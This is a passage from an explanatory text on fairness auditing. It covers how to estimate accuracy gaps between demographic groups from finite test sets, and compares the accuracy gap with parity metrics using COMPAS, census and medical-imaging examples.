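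On the COMPAS data, one learned group had an especially high share of non-white men under 45, and the other had more non-white women aged 25 to 45. To test whether this explained the method's success, Cai and colleagues put all the people in the first category into one group by hand and all those in the second into another, then assigned everyone else at random.

| How they formed the two groups | Overall accuracy | People served at least as well by their own group's classifier |
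|---|---|---|
| By race | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| By hand, from race, sex and age | 62.5% | 81.4% |
| Learned by DAFH | 64.7% | 85.7% |

The hand-made groups improved accuracy over grouping by race by half a point, which is about a fifth of DAFH's improvement and smaller than the variation between runs. So although the learned groups were related to demographic groups, most of their value seems to have come from something else. The last column also compares classifiers within each method's own groups, so a high score there doesn't show that accuracy is similar across races.

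Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs are hard to evaluate in real applications where demographic data are missing. A team using one has to assume that its data resemble the labeled benchmarks on which the method succeeded, unless it can collect labels for at least a sample of its own cases.

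## Estimating the gap from a finite test set

However an evaluator forms the groups, each group's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of cases, so it can be too high or too low by chance. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. The highest is usually an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate, so the measured gap is larger, on average, than the true one. Even a model that is equally accurate for every group will almost always show a gap.

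### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose a test set has ten groups of 50 people, and the model's true accuracy is 90% for all of them. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of people, the measured accuracy of a group has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 4.2 \text{ points}.$$

If each measured accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between K groups of equal size is

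$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Gap}] \approx d_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $d_K$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two groups and 3.08 for ten. The ten groups therefore have an expected gap of about 13 points, although the true gap is zero.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected gap if the true gap is zero |
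|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 50 | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 250 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate here because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but exact binomial probabilities also give an expected gap of just under 13 points for ten groups of 50. The second and fourth rows both cover 500 people. Dividing them into ten groups instead of two makes the expected gap six times as large, even though the predictions are the same.

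Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects every common summary of group differences, including ratios and variances. They warn that it can distort comparisons between attributes. Suppose 5,000 people divide evenly into 15 age groups or 40 language groups, and true accuracy is 90% in every group. By the formula above, the expected gap is 5.7 points by age and 11.6 by language, so a team might try to fix a language problem that doesn't exist.

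The bias is smaller when one group's true accuracy is far below the rest. If nine of the ten groups have a true accuracy of 90% and the tenth has 60%, the tenth will almost always have the lowest measured accuracy. Selection then inflates only the highest accuracy, so the measured gap is about 6 points too large instead of 13. Subtracting 13 points from every measured gap would therefore overcorrect in cases like this one.

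### Choosing a minimum group size

A minimum group size keeps the smallest groups from determining the result. It can be based on the precision the evaluator needs. For a 95% interval of ±h around an accuracy of p, a group needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

people. At 90% accuracy, this is about 35 people for ±10 points and 140 for ±5.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for any result to show unequal treatment. The paper studies demographic parity, but the reasoning also applies to accuracy, because each prediction is either right or wrong, just as each decision is either positive or negative. If the model is wrong about 30% of people overall, it must be wrong about at least six members of a group of ten for the difference to be statistically significant. If it is right about 90% of people,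 a group needs at least 35 members, all classified correctly, to show that the model is more accurate for that group than overall.

A minimum group size may exclude the groups most in need of an audit. A report should list the excluded groups with their sizes, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for equal accuracy. Merging them into an "other" category is often worse, because they may have nothing in common.

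Giving small groups less weight has a similar drawback. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise a rule that multiplies each group's difference from overall performance by the group's share of the data. Suppose accuracy is 85% overall and 15% for one group. The 70-point difference counts as 0.7 points if the group makes up 1% of the data and as 14 points if it makes up 20%. Under this rule, a company could improve its score by collecting less data about the people its model serves worst.

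### Intervals for the groups and for the gap

Each group's accuracy should be reported with a confidence interval. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, fails when a small group has few errors. If the model is right about all 50 members of a group, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 92.9% to 100% for that group, and from 78.6% to 95.7% for a group with 45 correct out of 50. Ferrara and colleagues switch to Bayesian intervals when any of the counts in their calculation is below 30. Applied to accuracy, their rule would require at least 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions to use the textbook interval, so a group with 90% accuracy would need 300 people.

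With ten groups, separate 95% intervals all contain the true values only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of intervals or tests. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 tests covering 25 facial attributes, five detectors and two image generators, so it counts a difference as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01/250, or 0.00004.

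Intervals that hold for all groups at once also give an interval for the gap. If $L_g$ and $U_g$ are the lower and upper limits for group g, then

$$\max_g L_g - \min_g U_g \;\le\; \mathrm{Gap} \;\le\; \max_g U_g - \min_g L_g.$$

For instance, if one group's accuracy interval is 93% to 97% and the other's is 74% to 86%, the interval for the gap is 7 to 23 points. This interval is wide, but it remains valid even though the evaluator chose the best and worst groups after seeing the results. A negative lower limit would mean the data are compatible with no gap.

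*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops tighter bounds for audits with many overlapping groups, using the bootstrap, which resamples the test data with replacement to estimate how much a result varies. The method scales the error in each group's estimate by a factor that depends on the group's size, so larger groups get narrower margins. Bootstrapping the largest error across all groups would instead give every group the same margin. That margin can't be estimated reliably because estimates for tiny groups are so unstable, and it would be uselessly wide for large groups anyway.

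They also offer a less strict procedure that flags groups while limiting the expected share of false alarms. They applied it to data on 6,781 criminal defendants, looking among 58 groups formed from race, gender and age for those whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above average. They limited the expected share of false alarms to 10%.

In some audits, a minimum standard matters more than equality. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests of whether accuracy is at least c in every group. The "optimist" test assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" test assumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. By their formulas, if the required accuracy is 70%, a model can pass the optimist test with only 30 correct predictions in a group of 50 (60%), but it needs 40 (80%) to pass the pessimist test. The starting assumption matters most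 for small groups, because their data can rarely settle whether accuracy is at least c.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

A permutation test estimates how large a gap would arise if group membership made no difference to accuracy:

1. Mark each prediction as right or wrong, and calculate the measured gap.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the cases, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Find the best and worst groups in the shuffled data and calculate their gap.
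4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the measured one.

Each shuffle produces its own best and worst groups by chance, so the test accounts for the selection of extremes. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) confirms that shuffling is valid for comparing two plain proportions, such as group accuracies. It can give misleading results for false-negative rates and many other metrics, because the metric's variability can differ between groups even when its true value is the same. For those metrics, the paper recommends dividing the difference between groups by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling.

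A test based on the gap can miss a real difference when group sizes are very unequal. Suppose the model's accuracy is 92% and 87% in two groups of 1,000 and 90% in a group of 20. The two large groups differ by more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. But accuracy in the group of 20 varies so much that the average gap after shuffling is about 6 points, so a gap of 5 points does not look unusual. A chi-squared test of equal accuracy would detect the difference because it takes group size into account.

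Shuffling and resampling also assume that the cases are independent. If each speaker contributes many recordings, the evaluator should resample speakers instead of recordings.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails, and a correction

Bootstrapping the gap directly, as many evaluators would, tends to inflate the estimate further. The evaluator resamples the people in each group, recalculates the gap each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. The measured accuracies are already too spread out, and resampling adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues show that a resampled accuracy has nearly twice the variance of the original. In the example with ten groups of 50, the average bootstrapped gap is therefore about 18 points, compared with a measured gap of 13 and a true gap of zero.

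They recommend the variance of group accuracy as a summary because its bias has a simple formula. If $a_k$ is the measured accuracy of group k and $n_k$ its size, the corrected variance is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (a_k-\bar{a})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}.$$

The first term is the measured variance, and the second estimates how much of it comes from sampling. In the ten-group example, both terms average about 18 squared percentage points, so their difference averages roughly zero. If the difference is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. Its square root is a standard deviation in percentage points, which is easier to compare with the gap.

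For bootstrap intervals, they subtract the noise from both rounds of sampling. In each resample, $a^*_k(1-a^*_k)/n_k$ becomes

$$\frac{2a^*_k(1-a^*_k)}{n_k}-\frac{a^*_k(1-a^*_k)}{n_k^2},$$

where $a^*_k$ is the resampled accuracy. They tested the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 groups averaging 50 people. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
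|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all groups | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same in all groups | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true-positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

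The gap has no equally simple correction. It is safest to report the measured gap, the gap that chance alone would produce, and the corrected standard deviation. Software won't necessarily do this. PyTorch's metric, for example, does not include an uncertainty interval or a minimum group size.

### Training the model more than once

All these methods measure uncertainty about one trained model. Training also involves chance, because a random seed determines things like the order of the data. Testing a claim that a training *method* is fairer therefore requires repeating the training with different seeds.

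Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 points between runs. The usual error bar, a 95% bootstrap interval for a single run, was 1.76 points wide, less than half of that variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, also found that variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error.

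A larger test set doesn't solve this problem. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the bootstrap interval for the ratio of worst to best error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed (from 1.27 to 1.22). Ordinary validation didn't reveal the problem, because error rates on held-out recordings similar to the training data differed by only 0.04 points between seeds, while those on a more varied collection differed by 8.57 points.

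The gaps from two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds before the difference can be distinguished from training noise. Ginjala and colleagues normalized the gap in word error rate by dividing it by the overall error rate. For ethnic groups, the normalized gap had a standard deviation of 0.108 between seeds, so two systems had to differ by more than 0.30. They caution that six runs give only a rough estimate of this threshold. For most groupings, the choice of seed also mattered much less when they trained on more varied data and about twice as much of it.

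Some procedures involve almost no randomness. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a fairness correction for an early-warning system with 20 seeds and got practically identical results. The only measurable variation was in the smallest group, the 778 people whose age category was "Unknown", where the false-positive rate varied by at most half a percentage point.

For a deployed product, the relevant gap is that of the model people will use. For a training method, the evaluator should report the gap from every run and each group's average accuracy across runs, since the group with the lowest accuracy can also change between runs. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove sampling error from the test set, because every run is tested on the same people.

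### Pooling information across small groups

Combining race, age and sex quickly produces tiny groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used test sets of 5,000 diabetes patients. Four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients.

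Pooling improves the estimate for a small group by borrowing information from the others. One version, empirical Bayes, moves each measured accuracy towards the average:

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \hat{\mu} + \frac{\hat{\tau}^2}{\hat{\tau}^2+\hat{\sigma}_g^2}\,(a_g-\hat{\mu}).$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average across groups, $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies, and $\hat{\sigma}_g$ is the standard error for group g. Suppose the average is 85%, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a group of ten has a measured accuracy of 60%. Its standard error is about 11 points, so the estimate is 81%, much closer to the average than to the measured accuracy. If the group had 1,000 members, the estimate would be 61%.

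Herlihy and colleagues' own method also uses what the groups have in common. A regression predicts each group's accuracy from its race, age band and sex, along with clinical information such as earlier hospital visits. It includes a separate term for each of the 32 groups, in case a group's accuracy differs from what race, age and sex predict separately. A penalty shrinks terms that the data don't support. With no penalty, the method reproduces the measured accuracies, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same estimate. The method sets the penalty between these extremes by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held back from the fitting.

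About 74,000 hospital admissions served as the ground truth. Both kinds of pooling were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower that still contained the true value about as often as they should.

However, replacing the measured accuracies in the gap formula with pooled estimates tends to make the gap too small, because pooled estimates are less spread out than the true accuracies. If true accuracies vary by 5 points and every group has ten members, as in the example above, the pooled estimates vary by only about 2 points. A small group with truly low accuracy will look nearly average. A Bayesian analysis can avoid this by repeatedly drawing plausible true accuracies for all groups and calculating the gap in each draw.

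### Other ways to summarise the same accuracies

The table compares the accuracy gap with other summaries for five invented groups with accuracies of 95%, 93%, 92%, 90% and 80%, and shows the effect of adding more groups. These are true accuracies, so they have no sampling error.

| Summary | Original five | Plus five at 90% | Plus five at 80% | Plus one at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points | 25 points |
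| Ratio of accuracies, best to worst | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| Log of that ratio | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of error rates, worst to best | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 5.9 points | 3.9 points | 6.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Average minus worst | 10 points | 10 points | 5 points | 16.7 points |

The gap and the ratios can only stay the same or grow as groups are added. The standard deviation uses every group, and its square is closely related to the class-wise variance described earlier. The standard deviation falls when the new groups are near the average, even though the worst-served group is no better off. The distance between the average and the worst group can shrink even when the new groups are badly served. Adding five groups at 80% accuracy halves it, because they pull down the average.

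Ratios depend on the level of accuracy as well as the difference between groups. Accuracies of 99% and 98% differ by 1 point and have a ratio of 1.01, but the error rates are 1% and 2%, so mistakes are twice as common in one group. Accuracies of 60% and 59% also differ by 1 point, but their error ratio is only 1.03. The error ratio is more informative when mistakes are rare and serious, while the gap in points shows how many more people per 100 are affected.

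The logarithm makes it easier to combine ratios from several runs. Averaging logarithms treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite changes, so ratios of 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5. Taking the logarithm doesn't make the ratio more stable, however. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 99%, there is a 37% chance that it makes no mistakes on a sample of 100 people from that group, which makes the error ratio infinite or undefined.

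A ratio of error rates can also vary with overall performance. In Ginjala and colleagues' accent results, the ratio correlated with the overall error rate at 0.94 across training runs, and adjusting for overall error removed almost all the variation between seeds. For gender, the correlation was close to zero. Anyone reporting a ratio should therefore publish the underlying error rates too.

### A reported 69% reduction that rests on two patients

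Gu and colleagues used the gap to judge several ways of training a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to diagnose glaucoma from retinal photographs. They mainly compared non-Hispanic patients, Hispanic patients and patients whose ethnicity was "Unknown". In the full dataset, the largest group was 21 times the size of the smallest. They trained each model once, with the same seed, and tested it on 2,000 patients.

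The paper gives percentages for each group in the test set, not numbers of patients. But group sizes of 1,816, 76 and 108 reproduce all the published accuracies, so we can recover the number of correct diagnoses.

| Training method | Non-Hispanic, of 1,816 | Hispanic, of 76 | Unknown, of 108 | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 908 | 41 | 54 | 3.95 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 970 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 |
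| Penalty on the gap (FR-LoRA) | 971 | 44 | 56 | 6.04 |
| More weight for small groups (GR-LoRA) | 965 | 41 | 57 | 1.17 |
| Penalty and weights together | 969 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 |

Gu and colleagues highlight a 69% reduction in the gap, from 3.80 points to 1.17. Accuracy was highest for Hispanic patients in every model, and the gap shrank because GR-LoRA diagnosed two fewer of them correctly. Accuracy for the "Unknown" group, which was lowest, didn't change. This is *levelling down*, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the worse-served one.

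Chance could easily account for the whole reduction. Both models diagnosed the same patients, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many diagnoses changed. The evidence for a real effect is strongest if exactly two Hispanic patients' results changed, both from right to wrong. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, both would go in the same direction half the time. The evidence would be weaker if more results changed and partly cancelled out.

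There may have been no ethnic gap to reduce in the first place. Suppose the true accuracy is 53.5% for all three groups. The standard errors are then 1.2 points for non-Hispanic patients, 5.7 for Hispanic patients and 4.8 for the "Unknown" group. With three groups, the gap is half the sum of the three pairwise differences, so the normal approximation gives

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Gap}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,(5.8+4.9+7.5) = 7.3 \text{ points},$$

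where the numbers in brackets are the standard errors of the differences. All five measured gaps are smaller than this. A model with exactly equal true accuracy would score 1.17 points or less in only about 2% of such test sets, so GR-LoRA's result looks *more* equal than perfect equality usually would.

The same calculation casts doubt on the paper's explanation for the penalty's odd results. Penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave gaps of 2.10, 6.04 and 2.01 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that the middle setting favoured the Hispanic group too strongly. But compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the model with that setting was correct for one more Hispanic patient and one fewer "Unknown" patient, which was enough to widen the gap by 2.2 points.

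Their results for other attributes are mixed. If the test set has the same racial mix as the full dataset, chance alone would produce a gap by race of about 4.8 points on average, more than the 4.36 measured after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is stronger for gender, where the measured gap was 4.51 points and chance would produce about 1.8. The measured gender gap is almost exactly two standard errors, which is just enough for significance in a single test but not after correcting for testing three attributes.

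The "Unknown" group is a missing-data category whose members may be Hispanic or non-Hispanic, yet it had the lowest accuracy in four of the five models and so determined the size of the gap. Without it, the gap would be 3.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8 with GR-LoRA, compared with 4.7 expected by chance. Such a category can also cause problems in automated corrections. The method examined in *Fairness Theatre* treats the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, which for age meant people whose age was unknown.

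Repeating the training would probably have revealed more uncertainty. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, trained other glaucoma models three times each on a Harvard dataset with the same number of patients and the same split. In one variant, the AUC for Hispanic patients had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, compared with 1.9 for non-Hispanic patients. They couldn't reproduce FairCLIP's reported fairness improvement. Training with more seeds would not fix the shortage of Hispanic patients in the test set. At an accuracy near 53%, a standard error of 1 point requires about 2,500 patients in a group, more than Gu and colleagues had in their entire test set.

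## What the gap shows and hides next to parity metrics

An evaluator who has sensitive-attribute labels, and enough people in each group to measure accuracy precisely, can compare the accuracy gap with parity metrics calculated on the same predictions. The two often lead to different conclusions because a group's accuracy is an average of its true positive and true negative rates, weighted by how common each outcome is in that group. An accuracy gap can therefore appear even when error rates are equal across groups, and groups with very different error rates can have the same accuracy.

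### How base rates create a gap

Recall that a group's accuracy is an average of its true-positive and true-negative rates, weighted by its base rate:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(g) = \pi_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{TNR}_g.$$

If equalized odds holds, groups a and b have the same TPR and the same TNR. Subtracting one accuracy from the other then leaves

$$\mathrm{Gap} = |\pi_a-\pi_b| \times |\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR}|.$$

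A model can satisfy equalized odds and still have an accuracy gap if base rates differ between groups. This is the effect seen earlier with prediction classes, where two groups had a gap only because their mixes of classes differed. For example, if TPR is 90% and TNR is 70% in both groups, and the base rate is 80% in group J and 30% in group K, accuracy is 86% in J and 76% in K. Accuracy is lower in K because it has a larger share of negatives, which the model recognises less well.

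Whether this gap is unfair depends on the harm the errors cause. Group K has 24 errors per 100 people and group J has 14, which matters if all errors are about equally harmful. But an engineer who responds by looking for lower-quality data on group K will find nothing wrong. The remedy, if there is one, is to improve the true negative rate for everyone.

Demographic parity also depends on base rates. Under equalized odds, the difference in positive predictions is

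$$|\pi_a-\pi_b| \times |\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}|,$$

which is 0.5 × 60, or 30 points, in the example. With unequal base rates, the two parity metrics can both be satisfied only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the predictions carry no information about the outcome. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity for this reason. The same check is worthwhile before interpreting an accuracy gap. Equal accuracy is easier to combine with equalized odds, since both hold at any base rates if TPR equals TNR, as in the parole example.

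### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

The reverse case is more dangerous because the evaluator sees nothing to investigate. In this example, half of each group has a positive true outcome.

| Measure | Group J | Group K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| True-negative rate | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **0 points** |
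| Positive predictions | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Precision of positive predictions | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

If a positive prediction means a loan, the model refuses 30% of the applicants in group K who would have repaid, but only 10% of those in group J. It approves 30% of the applicants in J who will default, compared with 10% in K. Both groups have the same overall error rate, but the errors favour J over K.

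Grazioso and colleagues give an extreme example in which a bank's model approves every man and refuses every woman, although half of each sex would repay. The model is 50% accurate for both sexes, so the accuracy gap is zero, but demographic parity and equalized odds are each violated by 100 percentage points, the maximum.

Such cancellation is easiest to overlook when the positive outcome is rare. If 5% of people in each group have a disease, the TNR has 19 times as much weight in accuracy as the TPR. Suppose a model detects 90% of the sick people in group J and 60% in group K, the rates that Grazioso and colleagues use to explain equal opportunity. That 30-point difference lowers K's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and a TNR 1.6 points higher in K would cancel that loss. The two groups would then have equal accuracy, even though sick people in group K would be four times as likely to go undiagnosed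 as those in group J.

### COMPAS

The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool's maker, Northpointe, calls 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table is calculated from its published counts, with differences taken before rounding.

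| Measure | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 points |
| **Accuracy** | **63.8%** | **67.0%** | **3.2 points** |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 points |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| Precision of those scores | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |

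An evaluator who calculated only the accuracy gap would have found 3.2 points, which few people would call alarming, although at about 2.6 standard errors it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would have missed that Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a medium or high score, and that white defendants with a new arrest were much more likely than comparable Black defendants to have a low score.

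We can calculate how these differences cancel. Write Δ for the figure in group a minus the figure in group b, and a bar for the plain average of the two. Then

$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc} = \bar{\pi}\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\bar{\pi})\,\Delta\mathrm{TNR} + \Delta\pi\,(\overline{\mathrm{TPR}}-\overline{\mathrm{TNR}}).$$

With Black defendants as group a, the three terms are +9.0, −11.7 and −0.4 points, which sum to −3.2 before rounding. The higher true-positive rate for Black defendants nearly offsets their lower true-negative rate, and the difference in base rates contributes little.

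The size of the COMPAS accuracy gap still depends heavily on base rates, the share of people in each group who reoffended, because they determine how much each type of error counts toward accuracy. If both groups kept their false positive and false negative rates but had a base rate of 52%, the gap would be zero. At a shared base rate of 10%, it would be 17 points.

This dependence mattered in practice because ProPublica's sample had too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the criminal records ended in spring 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped people screened after that date if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, which added 998 reoffenders. The next table shows the effect of removing them.

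| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Barenstein's conclusion that the mistake had little effect on accuracy is true of overall accuracy (65.4% before the correction and 65.8% after), but the accuracy gap between Black and white defendants doubled, from 3.2 to 6.5 points. The corrected data has fewer reoffenders, so accuracy depends more on COMPAS's true-negative rate, which is low for Black defendants and high for white defendants. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly changed, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

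Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected that finding. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the error rates ignore the different base rates, and defends the tool on the grounds of "accuracy equity" and predictive parity. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

Both sides could be right because of the way precision depends on the base rate. Rearranging the definition of precision (PPV) gives

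$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives. *Bias in the Machine?* describes the dispute over these metrics as a disagreement about which kind of fairness should govern decisions about liberty, since no technical adjustment could have satisfied both sides.

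Equal accuracy would not have been a compromise between the parity metrics. If COMPAS's precision had been 61% and its true-positive rate 63% for both races, close to the real overall figures, predictive parity and equal opportunity would have held exactly. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, the false-positive rates would have been 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a smaller difference than the real one. But accuracy would have been 60% for Black defendants and 70% for white defendants, a gap about three times as large as the real one.

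Readers of the original analysis also need to check what "accuracy" means. ProPublica reports a "predictive accuracy" of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, but this figure is concordance, or how often the scores rank two people correctly by risk. It also reports that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants, which is precision. Depending on the figure quoted, the tool appears equally accurate for both races, more accurate for Black defendants, or more accurate for white defendants.

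### Disagreement on census data

Grazioso and colleagues compared the metrics on a three-class problem. They divided the people in the Adult census dataset into low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and measured the differences between men and women. They also merged the two low-income classes after the model had made its predictions, to see what a two-class evaluation would have found.

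| Difference between men and women | Three classes | High income or not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 3.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Predictive parity | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Demographic parity | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Equalized odds | 33.4 | 17.8 |

In the three-class evaluation, the violation of equalized odds is nine times the accuracy gap. Part of this contrast arises because Grazioso and colleagues report equalized odds as the largest of nine differences, one for each pair of true and predicted class, and demographic parity as the largest of three. The accuracy gap between two groups is a single difference, so it is less likely to be large.

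The rest of the contrast comes from two kinds of error that partly offset each other. Merging the low-income classes turns every confusion between them into a correct prediction, and the gap rises from 3.7 to 12.5 points. One sex must therefore have had more mistakes about income, while the other had more confusions between the two low-income classes, with a difference of at least 9 points in those confusions. Three-class accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, which hides most of the difference in mistakes about income.

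Grazioso and colleagues conclude that accuracy can mislead as a fairness metric. Most fairness metrics implement one of three conditions: independence (the basis of demographic parity), separation (equalized odds) or sufficiency (predictive parity). Equal accuracy corresponds to none of them. It requires only that groups have the same overall share of correct decisions, so it permits what they call "vastly different types of errors across protected groups".

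The argument is right that equal accuracy is not enough to show that a model is fair. It is weaker as an objection to treating unequal accuracy as evidence of unfairness. A group for which a model makes twice as many mistakes has a reason to complain, even if nobody has derived that complaint from one of the three conditions.

### The Fairness Disagreement Index

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure disagreement between metrics with a single number. The *Fairness Disagreement Index* (FDI) compares how different metrics rate the same groups:

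$$\mathrm{FDI} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D_{ij}+\tfrac{1}{2}R_{ij}\right).$$

Here N is the number of metrics. $D_{ij}$ is the difference between metrics i and j, averaged over the groups after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1. $R_{ij}$ is the average difference between a group's ranks on the two metrics. An FDI of 0 means the metrics agree completely, and Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

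The experiment used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs without demographic labels. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Alsayed sorted people into four groups by the first letter of their names and calculated accuracy, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate for each group. Across a range of decision thresholds, the FDI was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet, a standard face-recognition model, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for ArcFace, another face-recognition model. Alsayed concludes that disagreement is a general property of fairness metrics.

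The published group results don't support that conclusion.

| First letter of name | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| G–L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M–R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S–Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order, from best to worst. However, the FDI formula doesn't account for the fact that high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad. If we enter the figures as they stand, accuracy appears to rank the groups in reverse, and the FDI is 0.91. If we replace accuracy with the overall error rate, the FDI falls to 0.02. The published index values come from other thresholds, so this calculation doesn't reproduce them, but it suggests that much of the reported disagreement could come from the direction of the scales.

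The accuracies are also impossible. A group's overall error rate is an average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, so it must lie between them. The first group's error rate must therefore be between 3% and 5%, which makes its accuracy at least 95%, not 90%. Readers can use the base-rate formula to check published tables quickly for mistakes like this.

Alsayed observes that as the threshold rises, the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates can move in opposite directions. This is sound in principle, because a higher threshold makes the model accept fewer pairs as matches, which lowers false positives and raises false negatives. In the study, the accuracy gap reportedly shrank from about 17 points to 7 as the threshold rose, while worst-group accuracy fell sharply at high thresholds.

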